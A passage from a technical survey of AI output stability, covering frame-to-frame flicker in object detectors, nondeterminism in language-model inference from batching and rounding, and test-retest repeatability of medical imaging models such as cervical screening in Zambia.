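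Tung and colleagues also altered the images before passing them to the detectors. Sharpening edges or saving each frame in WebP, a compressed picture format, raised consistency by up to 5.1% without reducing accuracy. Compression made outputs less stable in Paul and colleagues' experiment, but they used video compression, which treats successive frames differently. Compressing each frame separately may remove some of the fine noise that differs between frames.

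### Stability in three dimensions

A 3D detector places a box in the space around the car, so a stability index for it has to include distance and heading as well as size. Small distance errors can cause large speed errors. If the reported distance of a parked car has an independent error in each frame with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a speed estimate from two frames a tenth of a second apart has a standard deviation of about 4.2 m/s (0.3 × √2/0.1). This problem would show up in the standard deviation of the distance error but not in a count of missed detections.

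Heading needs its own term because overlap does not detect a reversal. A box that turns by 180 degrees occupies the same space, so its overlap with the true box stays the same, but the planner may now predict that the car will drive the other way. A tester also has to measure heading differences around a circle, because otherwise a change from 359 degrees to 1 degree counts as 358 degrees instead of 2.

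### Counts in a nearly static scene

Paul and colleagues use a simpler score, based only on the number of correct detections. For neighbouring frames, it is

F2 = |tp(i) − tp(i+1)| / mean[gt(i), gt(i+1)],

where tp is the number of correctly detected objects and gt is the true number. A similar score, F10, divides the difference between the highest and lowest counts in ten frames by the average true number. If 20 cars are present and the detector finds 15 and then 13 of them, F2 is 10%. If it finds 15 both times but misses different cars, F2 is zero, even though several cars have appeared or disappeared.

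The researchers removed motion, video compression and flickering light from their scene of model cars and people, then tested whether the camera's automatic settings still changed the detector's output. Reducing the camera's maximum exposure time from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second lowered the largest F2 value from 13.0% to 8.7%. This supports their explanation that varying exposure disturbs the detector, although a shorter exposure also changes the images in other ways.

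They then retrained the last part of YOLOv5 on 34,000 consecutive frames from real security cameras. On a road video, the largest F2 value fell from 42.1% to 32.5%. A simple tracker that opened a new track whenever an object reappeared produced 157 tracks for 29 real objects with the original detector and 94 with the retrained one. Surplus tracks therefore fell by about half, from 128 to 65, but most objects still had several tracks.

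### Scores without human labels

Marking every object in every frame takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for other references. In video segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, one approach estimates how each pixel moves and compares its labels before and after the movement. This fails when the movement estimate is wrong or another object hides the pixel. In *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021) instead match each pixel to the most similar-looking pixel anywhere in the neighbouring frame, using a separate network to judge similarity.

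Let c* be the similarity of this best match, and c† the similarity of the best match that has the same label. If the labels are consistent, the two matches are usually the same and c†/c* equals 1. If the model labels a patch of road "road" in one frame and "pavement" in the next, the best match with the same label is less similar and the ratio falls. The full formula subtracts the frame's average from each similarity and averages the ratios over all pixels. It does this in both directions between the frames and takes the lower result. On a driving video, the best match belonged to the same class 94.4% of the time. The method needs no human labels, but a model that labels the whole image as road would still score as perfectly consistent.

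Rosasco, Volta and colleagues, in *BTQS*, compared newer detectors in 2026 by using their majority opinion in place of human labels. They ran YOLO11, RT-DETR, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on about 1,800 surveillance videos with 13.3 million frames. For each frame, they recorded only whether a detector found at least one person. The reference was positive if at least two of the four detectors did. Each detector's score is

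0.4 × tIoU + 0.4 × sIoU + 0.2 × F1 − 0.5 × J − 0.3 × C.

The first three terms improve a detector's score when it agrees with the other detectors about when and where people appear. J measures how far the start and end of each detected period are from the nearest ones in the reference, as a share of the video's length. C is the amount of computation used.

YOLO11 had the highest average score, 0.62, although its timing error J was the worst of the four (0.031, compared with 0.020 for Faster R-CNN). It ranked first because it needed much less computation. Adding the computation penalty back to the published averages puts Faster R-CNN first, at 0.71, and YOLO11 last, at 0.68. The published ranking therefore doesn't show which detector is steadiest, though an engineer with limited computing power may still want the score to include computation.

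The comparison also depended on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, RetinaNet found a person in 93% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 88%. At 0.75, the figures were 35% and 67%. Rosasco and colleagues therefore gave each detector its own threshold, between 0.4 and 0.7, so that all four reported people about equally often. Agreement between the detectors still doesn't prove that they are accurate. If all four miss a person in the same dark corner, the reference misses them too, and a better detector that still finds the person gets a lower score. Flicker also isn't recorded if another person is in view.

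### Labels and correct changes

The scores differ in how much human work they require and in whether they mistake a correct change for instability.

| Score | Human labels needed | Can it penalise a correct change? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip probability | None | Yes, if the scene changes |
| Neighbour accuracy | Class of the chosen frame | Yes, if the object leaves but its old label still applies to the next frame |
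| Worst-frame accuracy | Class of every frame, and a check that the frames look alike | Only if the reviewers make a mistake |
| Fragment error and consistency | Box and identity of every object | Yes, if annotators keep marking a person whom a van completely hides |
| Centre, scale and ratio errors | Box and identity of every object | No, because they follow the true box |
| F2 and F10 | Boxes around all objects | Yes, if a car drives away |
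| Perceptual consistency | None | Sometimes, if a new object has no similar-looking match |
| BTQS | None, but several detectors | Yes, if most of the other detectors miss the change |

A detector that finds nothing gets a perfect score for fragment error and consistency, even when human labels are used. Testers should therefore report both measures together with accuracy. If the detector's output will go to a tracker, they should also report how many consecutive frames each miss lasts.

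### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images produce text instead of boxes, so their flip rate is the share of answers that change when the image is altered. When Wani and colleagues shifted the images given to Qwen3-VL-2B, 6.2% of its answers changed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency by requiring repeated success. Its benchmark has 544 text and image questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family contains an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

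The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variations within a family of questions, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

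Part of this fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. As with worst-frame accuracy, the score falls as the number of required successes rises, so scores from tests with different numbers of tries are not comparable. The stricter score is still the relevant one for someone who wants to automate a task and can't check each answer.

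The choice of questions also affects the rates. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Models would probably do better on easy, unfiltered questions. The result also combines different kinds of failure. A failure after a change of wording is a prediction flip. But if the variation changes the objects in a picture, the correct answer may change too, and a failure shows uneven ability rather than instability. A model that fails only one of several tries at exactly the same question shows run-to-run variation.

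## Repeated runs: different outputs for the identical input

A model can give different outputs for the same input because of deliberate random choices and rounding. Most measurements of this variation come from language models, in which a tiny numerical difference can change the answer.

### Deliberate randomness

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

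pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the temperature T controls how strongly the model favours high scores. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

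The draw of each token uses a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the seed makes a run repeatable if the model, the text it receives and the arithmetic also stay the same. They focus mainly on agents, in which a language model also takes actions. When a customer asks for a refund, an agent might check the account in one run and pass the case to a human in the next, because the model drew a different token.

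Image classifiers and detectors don't normally draw their outputs at random, but dropout can make their outputs vary between runs. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, and engineers normally use it only during training. If they leave it on afterwards, the same image gets a different score each time. Some do this deliberately and treat the spread of the scores as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

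### How rounding changes an answer

Many language models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

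The order of such additions depends on how the computer divides the work. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations in parallel. A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, such as a sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a kernel's order of additions can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together.

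Suppose the kernel has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request, and the GPU has two processing units. With one request, one unit calculates a + b, the other calculates c + d, and the kernel adds the results. With four requests, there is enough work for each unit to handle two whole requests, so each unit adds a request's numbers in the order ((a + b) + c) + d. The total for the original request may now differ in its last digits, although its four numbers are the same.

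*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes language models' varying outputs to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. It rejects the common explanation that the cause is the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. The models' kernels don't add numbers in order of arrival, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives results that match to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore returns the same answers. But each user controls only one request, and the batch size changes with everyone else's traffic.

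The resulting shift in the scores can change the output when the two leading tokens have similar probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so at temperature zero the model produced a different word.

Once two runs differ by one token, they continue from different texts, because the model chooses each token based on its own earlier output. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 350 answers of 512 tokens one at a time and then repeated the requests under normal server traffic. The repeated answers commonly matched the originals for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most then differed again almost immediately.

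### How often answers diverge

Horace He and his colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They received 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

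Individual tokens flip much less often than whole answers. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the batched outputs of five smaller models with a repeatable reference. Up to the first difference in each answer, the models chose a different token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. If the chance is 0.5% at each step and the steps are independent, 63% of 200-token answers will contain at least one flip.

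*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) measured the effect on test scores. It tested four models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

The largest effect appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. On 30 competition problems from AIME'24, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem typically had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviations were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

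Repeated runs can produce different text but similar scores. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point on more than 90% of the problems, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Many of the differently worded answers may have reached the same result, and some gains and losses may have cancelled out.

Longer number formats reduce the variation because they round less. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the tokens that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, ranked highest when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The table combines their results with those of Yuan and colleagues for the reasoning model on AIME'24.

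| Number format | Bits that store digits | Token flips in 32,640 steps | Standard deviation of AIME'24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 320 | 9.2 points |
| float16 | 10 | 45 | 5.7 points |
| float32 | 23 | 0 | 0 points |

Averaging over many sampled answers also makes test scores steadier. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem in bfloat16, the reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 answers, this fell to 0.4 points. The float32 figure was no lower (0.7 points), so most of the remaining variation probably came from random sampling rather than rounding.

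Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities varied between repeated runs of four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip. They repeated each of ten questions 50 times alongside other requests. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar for all the models and chips.

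The conversion from scores to probabilities explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens, changing the difference between their scores by a small amount Δ changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)Δ. A score change of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could estimate how fragile an answer is from the probabilities in a single run, instead of repeating the run many times.

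The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. The studies used different models, chips and methods of comparing runs.

Whether the effect appears can also depend on the length of the text. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, margins for 384-token texts shifted at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at no steps in batches of 32. Margins for 512-token texts did not shift at any of these batch sizes. A developer who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batching has no effect.

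### The cost of repeatable outputs

The most direct remedy is to make kernels batch-invariant, so that they add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. These kernels are slower because they can no longer adapt to the amount of work. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after the researchers improved one kernel. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a 235-billion-parameter model, where one generation step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4.

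SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, offer modes based on this approach. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 24% to 36%. It also slows responses for users who don't need repeatable answers. In one test, the server generated 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests in normal mode. When one of them required a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

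LLM-42 generates tokens with fast kernels, then checks them by recalculating a fixed number of recent tokens at a time, so the order of additions is always the same. If a token differs, the system replaces it, discards everything after it and continues from there. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. In a test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the workloads.

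Chu and colleagues reduce the overhead further by checking only the steps where a flip is likely. If rounding can change each score by at most ε, the leading score can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε, so a flip is possible only if the margin between them is at most 2ε. Their method, MarginGate, rechecks a token when its margin is below a threshold based on this idea.

This made all the tested answers repeatable while checking 18.6% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. It added about half as much delay as checking every token, but for the DeepSeek reasoning model it checked 49.5% of steps. Chu and colleagues chose each threshold by testing it on sample problems, so the method does not guarantee repeatable answers to new problems. Narrow margins also don't explain every flip. In about 10% of the reasoning model's flips, the token chosen in one run was not among the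 50 highest-scoring tokens in the other.

Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant with CoRun, which processes each prompt separately and then fills empty places in the batch with dummy requests while it generates the answers. The fast kernels then add each request's numbers in the same order every time, with a few exceptions that CoRun handles separately. A generation step took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, compared with 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels.

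Using float32 avoids most flips without new kernels, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the model as 16-bit numbers and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to give its leading token a wider margin. This reduced the share of answers that differed between single and batched runs from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the share of mathematics problems it solved fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining token flips occurred at margins as wide as before, so a checker like MarginGate would need about the same threshold. They trained only models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming.

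A deterministic mode may also fail to produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang produced scores that matched to the last bit. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B and one kernel, it passed 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and none of 90 when the server divided the same prompt into pieces of different sizes. A mismatch in the last bit need not change the text, but it shows that removing the effect of batch size does not guarantee identical scores.

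Vosti, a program tested by its own developers, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Its developers also used software to check a mathematical proof that neither scheduling nor the reuse of stored calculations changes its scores. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than either program's normal mode.

### The dispute over determinism

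Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that repeatable answers are the wrong goal, because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers and giving the same one every time hides the others. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer when it samples at random. At temperature zero, a tester could repeat the request 1,000 times and see only the same safe answer. With random sampling, 300 tries would have a 95% chance of producing the dangerous answer at least once.

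They also argue that determinism harms methods that improve reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking a vote. They want the frequencies of different answers to stay the same across seeds and hardware, and the meaning and safety of the answers to remain stable, instead of requiring identical text.

This is a good argument against judging a model by one answer per question, but not against repeatable arithmetic. A tester can use batch-invariant kernels with 1,000 different seeds, examine the spread of the answers and regenerate any of them later. SGLang's deterministic mode already supports this, because the same request and seed always give the same sample. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation and accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits. Exact repetition also slows inference, so Gond and colleagues'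 approach of providing it only on request seems sensible.

Debugging is harder when engineers can't reproduce a run exactly, because they can mistake a fault for ordinary variation. *DiFR* describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The fault prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

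Accident investigators could face a similar problem. Suppose a detector gave a pedestrian a score of 0.49999 just before a crash, when the threshold was 0.5. If investigators run the recorded frame on another computer and get 0.50001, they may wrongly conclude that the car detected her. A log of the original scores would prevent this mistake. But to find out which part of the image lowered her score, they would have to rerun the model and know that it behaves as it did in the car.

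Investigators trying to reproduce an output would need the original software and compatible hardware. Zhao and colleagues, for example, do not promise identical outputs on a different type of chip or with a different version of the kernels. Investigators would also need the original model, because retraining on the same data might not reproduce it. In experiments with a small network, *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) found that numerical variation during training affected the outputs more than variation when the trained network ran.

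Replaying an agent's actions takes even more information. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing a seed does not stop a web page or a database from changing. Investigators would need records of the documents the agent retrieved and the results its tools returned, as well as the model's inputs.

Approximate replay can reveal faults even when exact replay is impossible. *DiFR* runs the model again on a trusted system with the original seed and compares each token with the recorded answer. With a correctly configured model, more than 98% of tokens matched. Larger differences can reveal a wrong temperature or a model the provider has compressed to save money.

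### Vision models

Rounding errors can change which boxes a detector reports. They usually do not spread from one frame to the next, as they do through generated text, because a detector usually processes each frame separately. In *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, Li (2025) ran image models on a CPU, on a GPU and with compiler-optimised code. In one detector, the raw outputs differed by no more than about 0.00001, but the candidate boxes came out in a different order, so duplicate-box removal kept different boxes. Sorting the boxes by score, and by position when scores were tied, restored agreement without a noticeable loss of speed.

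Li's overall results are harder to interpret. The outputs agreed in 72% of 672 checks, but Li's program also counted crashes as failures. Tiny rounding differences can't explain most of the failures, because raising the permitted difference from a millionth to a thousandth removed only 4 of 48 failures.

Some vision software adds numbers in the order they arrive, unlike the language-model kernels that He examined. *Detectable by Design* reports this for a model that selects distinctive points on three-dimensional shapes. The model's scores differed by less than 0.0003 between two runs with the same seed. These differences changed 0.1% of the selected points on average, and at most 2% on any one shape. When the researchers repeated the evaluation on a second machine, the results agreed for 99.7% of frame pairs.

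An older experiment found no effect from the processor. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) ran one classifier on the same photographs on five phones with different chips. The outputs differed between phones in 0.64% of cases, but these differences disappeared when the photographs were in PNG format, which preserves every pixel exactly. The phones had therefore probably decoded the compressed photographs differently.

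These studies are small, but a calculation also suggests that rounding causes little flicker. For the pedestrian whose score averages 0.52, with noise of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.5, if rounding can move the score by 0.00001, it can reverse the decision only when the score is within 0.00001 of the threshold. This happens in about one frame in 4,000, whereas image noise makes the decision differ in 27% of pairs of neighbouring frames.

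A detector can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still unstable. Paul and colleagues' detector, for example, always gave the same result for the same frame but flickered between neighbouring frames. Tung and colleagues attribute such changes to sensor noise and lighting, which alter the pixels even when a person sees no difference. Batch-invariant kernels would not remove this flicker, because the detector receives a different input with each frame. They would make the flicker appear in the same frames whenever an engineer replays the recording on the same system, which would make the cause easier to find.

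## Repeat-imaging studies: medical AI on two images of the same patient

A medical model that gives the same output every time it processes one photograph can still give a different output for a second photograph of the same patient taken a minute later. Test-retest studies measure how often this happens. Researchers usually take the two images within minutes or days of each other, so that the disease has no time to change and any difference between the outputs is instability.

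*The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* compares a medical model to a thermometer, which should give nearly the same reading when used twice on the same person. Most medical imaging models evaluate single images (polyp alerts in colonoscopy video are an exception), so no later frame can correct a wrong result.

### Limits of agreement and intraclass correlation

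Suppose a model gives patient i the scores xᵢ₁ and xᵢ₂, and let dᵢ be the difference between them. The limits of agreement are

mean(d) ± 1.96 × SD(d),

where SD is the standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall between these limits. Researchers often plot each patient's difference against the average of the two scores. This Bland–Altman plot reveals whether the model is less stable at some scores than at others.

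For quantities such as volumes, a percentage is more useful. The within-subject standard deviation and coefficient of variation are

s_w = √(Σ dᵢ² / 2n) and wCV = s_w / mean(x),

where n is the number of patients. The 2 is there because both measurements contribute to the difference.

*Deep learning models for deriving optimised measures of fat and muscle mass* (Thomas, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that outline fat and muscle on MRI scans of 49 cancer patients, each scanned twice before treatment. The coefficient of variation was about 4% for fat under the skin and 2% for the outer muscles, but 23% for the psoas, a small muscle beside the spine whose edges are hard to see.

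A doctor can attribute a change to the patient rather than to the measurement only if it falls outside the limits of agreement. With one of the models, the limits for fat under the skin were −10.7% and +12.0%. After 180 days of treatment, 16 of 38 patients had gained more than the upper limit and 8 had lost more than the lower one, although the group's average had not clearly changed. By the same calculation, a psoas muscle would have to shrink by about 47% or grow by about 88% to fall outside its limits.

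The most common summary in such studies hides this difference between tissues. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between patients:

ICC = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²),

where s_b is the standard deviation between patients. In Thomas and colleagues' study it typically exceeded 0.9, a level that researchers conventionally call excellent.

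A more varied group of patients raises the ICC even if the model is no more consistent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Infancy to Aging*, tested a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Its ICC was 0.994, but the differences between the two scans of the same person had a standard deviation of 1.71 years. These figures imply that the estimates varied between people with a standard deviation of almost 16 years. If that standard deviation were only 2 years and the model made the same errors, its ICC would be 0.73, which counts as moderate.

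Zhu and colleagues also note that their version of the ICC measures whether people keep the same ranking, not whether the two numbers match. If the second scan made everyone appear exactly five years older than the first did, this version would still equal 1.

### Flips at a treatment threshold

Doctors often have to use a score to decide whether to treat a patient. The table shows how often that decision would change between two images, assuming that patients' true scores and the errors are normally distributed and that the errors are equally large at every score. If the threshold is the median score, the share of patients who change class is arccos(ICC)/π. If only the highest-scoring tenth of patients are above the threshold, fewer change class overall, but they make up a large share of the positives.

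| ICC | Patients who change class, threshold at the middle | First-image positives who become negative, threshold at the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 10% |

Even with an "excellent" ICC of 0.90, a second image can reverse almost a third of the decisions to treat. Few patients have extreme scores, so most of those above a high threshold are only just above it, and a small change in score can move them below it.

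*Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication* (Hosny, Parmar and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that predicted whether patients would survive for two years. For 32 patients who had two CT scans within 15 minutes, the ICC between the predictions from the two scans was 0.91. *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* (Pai, Bontempi and colleagues, 2024) reported ICCs of 0.984 and 0.966 for two later models on scans of 26 patients from the same collection.

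Under the table's assumptions, with a threshold at the median, 14% of patients would change risk group on the second scan if the ICC were 0.91, and 6% if it were 0.984. Samples this small also can't rule out occasional changes. Even if none of 26 patients changed group, the true rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

### Cervical screening in Zambia

*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (Parham, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) includes a full table of how results changed between two photographs of the same woman. Nurses in Lusaka used a smartphone to take three pictures of each woman's cervix during one visit. A model then classified each picture as normal, indeterminate or precancer (which included cancer). The original model was almost useless on pictures from this phone, so the researchers retrained it with added pictures of 120 local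 women and tested it on other women.

| First picture | Second: normal | Second: indeterminate | Second: precancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 | 459 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 | 264 |
| Precancer | 8 | 19 | 170 | 197 |
| Total | 441 | 261 | 218 | 920 |

The class was the same for 722 women, or about 79%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because half of all results are "normal". Weighted kappa corrects for chance and also penalises large changes more than small ones:

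κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ.

Oᵢⱼ is the number of women with class i on the first picture and class j on the second, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two results were unrelated. The weight wᵢⱼ is 0 for no change, 1 for a change to a neighbouring class and 2 for a change between normal and precancer. In Zambia, 175 women moved by one class and 23 moved by two, so the weighted total is 175 + 2 × 23 = 221. Unrelated results would give a weighted total of about 782, so κ = 1 − 221/782 = 0.72, the value Parham and colleagues report.

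Many studies square the weights, so a change of two classes counts four times as much as a change of one. The same table then gives a kappa of 0.78. Two kappas are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same weights.

The second picture changed the class most often for women whose first result was indeterminate (34%, compared with 18% of those first called normal and 14% of those first called precancer). Most changes were into or out of the indeterminate class, rather than between normal and precancer. This protects women only if the clinic handles an indeterminate result differently from the other two, for example by asking a nurse to examine the woman again. If the clinic treated only women in the precancer class, the second picture would change the decision for 75 women (8%). If it also treated those with indeterminate results, the decision would change for 146 (16%).

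The model did not affect anyone's care in this study, but a flip could cause serious harm in a programme that relied on it. A "normal" result could send a woman home with a growing precancer. Nurses in Lusaka treat many women during the screening visit, by destroying or cutting out the abnormal tissue, so a "precancer" result could lead to immediate treatment that a woman does not need. The model placed 203 women in the precancer class on the first picture, including six without a usable second result, but only 47 of the 203 had confirmed precancer or cancer.

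Parham and colleagues intend the model for women who have tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Of the 203 women, 94 had tested negative for the high-risk types, so testing for HPV first would prevent many of the unnecessary treatments.

### Averaging over random dropout

One way to make a model's predictions more consistent is to leave dropout on after training and average many predictions for the same image. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) tested this on four tasks in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*. In one example, an ordinary model gave scores of 0.01 and 0.98 to two same-day photographs of the same precancerous cervix.

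They compared models without dropout with models that averaged 50 dropout predictions. The table gives their results for models with three to five severity classes. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which a model assigned different classes to images of the same patient.

| Task | Source of the further images | Disagreement, ordinary model | Disagreement, averaged dropout | Accuracy, ordinary → averaged |
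|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | Mirrored copy of the same X-ray | 25% | 10% | 69% → 72% |
| Cervical screening | Second photograph, same session | 38% | 24% | 47% → 52% |
| Breast density | Other standard mammogram views | 54% | 45% | 69% → 71% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | Other parts of the retina | 23% | 23% | 85% → 85% |

Only the cervical test used two photographs of the same view. The knee test is easier because a mirrored copy contains the same information. The breast test counts any disagreement among about five images per patient, so its 54% rate can't be compared with a rate for two images. In the eye test, the model had trained on only one of the three views.

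Lemay and colleagues suggest that ordinary training rewards confident predictions, so a model's score jumps between extremes near a class boundary. Averaging several predictions made with dropout gives intermediate scores more often, so two similar images receive similar scores. Averaging about 20 predictions was enough, and training with dropout helped even when the researchers switched it off afterwards.

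Averaging didn't help every model. When the eye model predicted severity as a single number instead of choosing a class, averaging raised disagreement from 16% to 47% and lowered accuracy from 86% to 79%. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences in training could account for some of the smaller changes.

In *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*, Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023) tried different networks, training methods and ways of labelling the images, and discarded the least repeatable options before comparing accuracy. Models that averaged dropout predictions had a mean quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for models without dropout. One type of vision transformer passed the repeatability stage but was the least accurate of the remaining networks.

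The chosen model reached a kappa of 0.86, and it classified only 0.69% of women as normal on one image and precancer on the other. In Zambia, the comparable figures were 0.78 and 2.5%. The women and cameras differed between the two studies, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of model alone.

### Skin, chest and retina

Many of a model's classifications can change even when its scores typically change little. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested models that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The models were as accurate as dermatologists on standard test images. When the researchers rotated, mirrored, brightened or darkened a photograph, or changed its contrast, the estimated probability of melanoma typically changed by only 1.4 percentage points. Yet for 16 of 101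 lesions in one collection, at least one of these changes moved the estimate across the treatment threshold.

Real repeat photographs caused more flips. Of 79 lesions that a clinic had photographed more than once, 24 (30%) scored above the threshold in one picture and below it in another. Clinics often photograph a lesion from different angles and distances, so some of these pictures probably differed more than two photographs of the same view would. Still, whether a patient is sent for a biopsy or reassured could depend on which picture the doctor uploads.

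Lemay and colleagues cite limits of agreement of ±30% for a chest X-ray model from 2020. Blurring or sharpening the image changed that model's output more than moving the patient did, so changing a hospital's image-processing software could make the results less stable.

Measurements taken from an image can also be unstable even when the model appears to outline the right structures. In *Evaluating the Impact of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Metrics on Retest Reliability*, Giesser, Turgut and colleagues (2024) photographed the eyes of 44 people twice with a five-minute break, and those of another 28 people on two occasions up to 14 days apart. The AutoMorph program outlined the blood vessels and calculated 76 measurements from each photograph.

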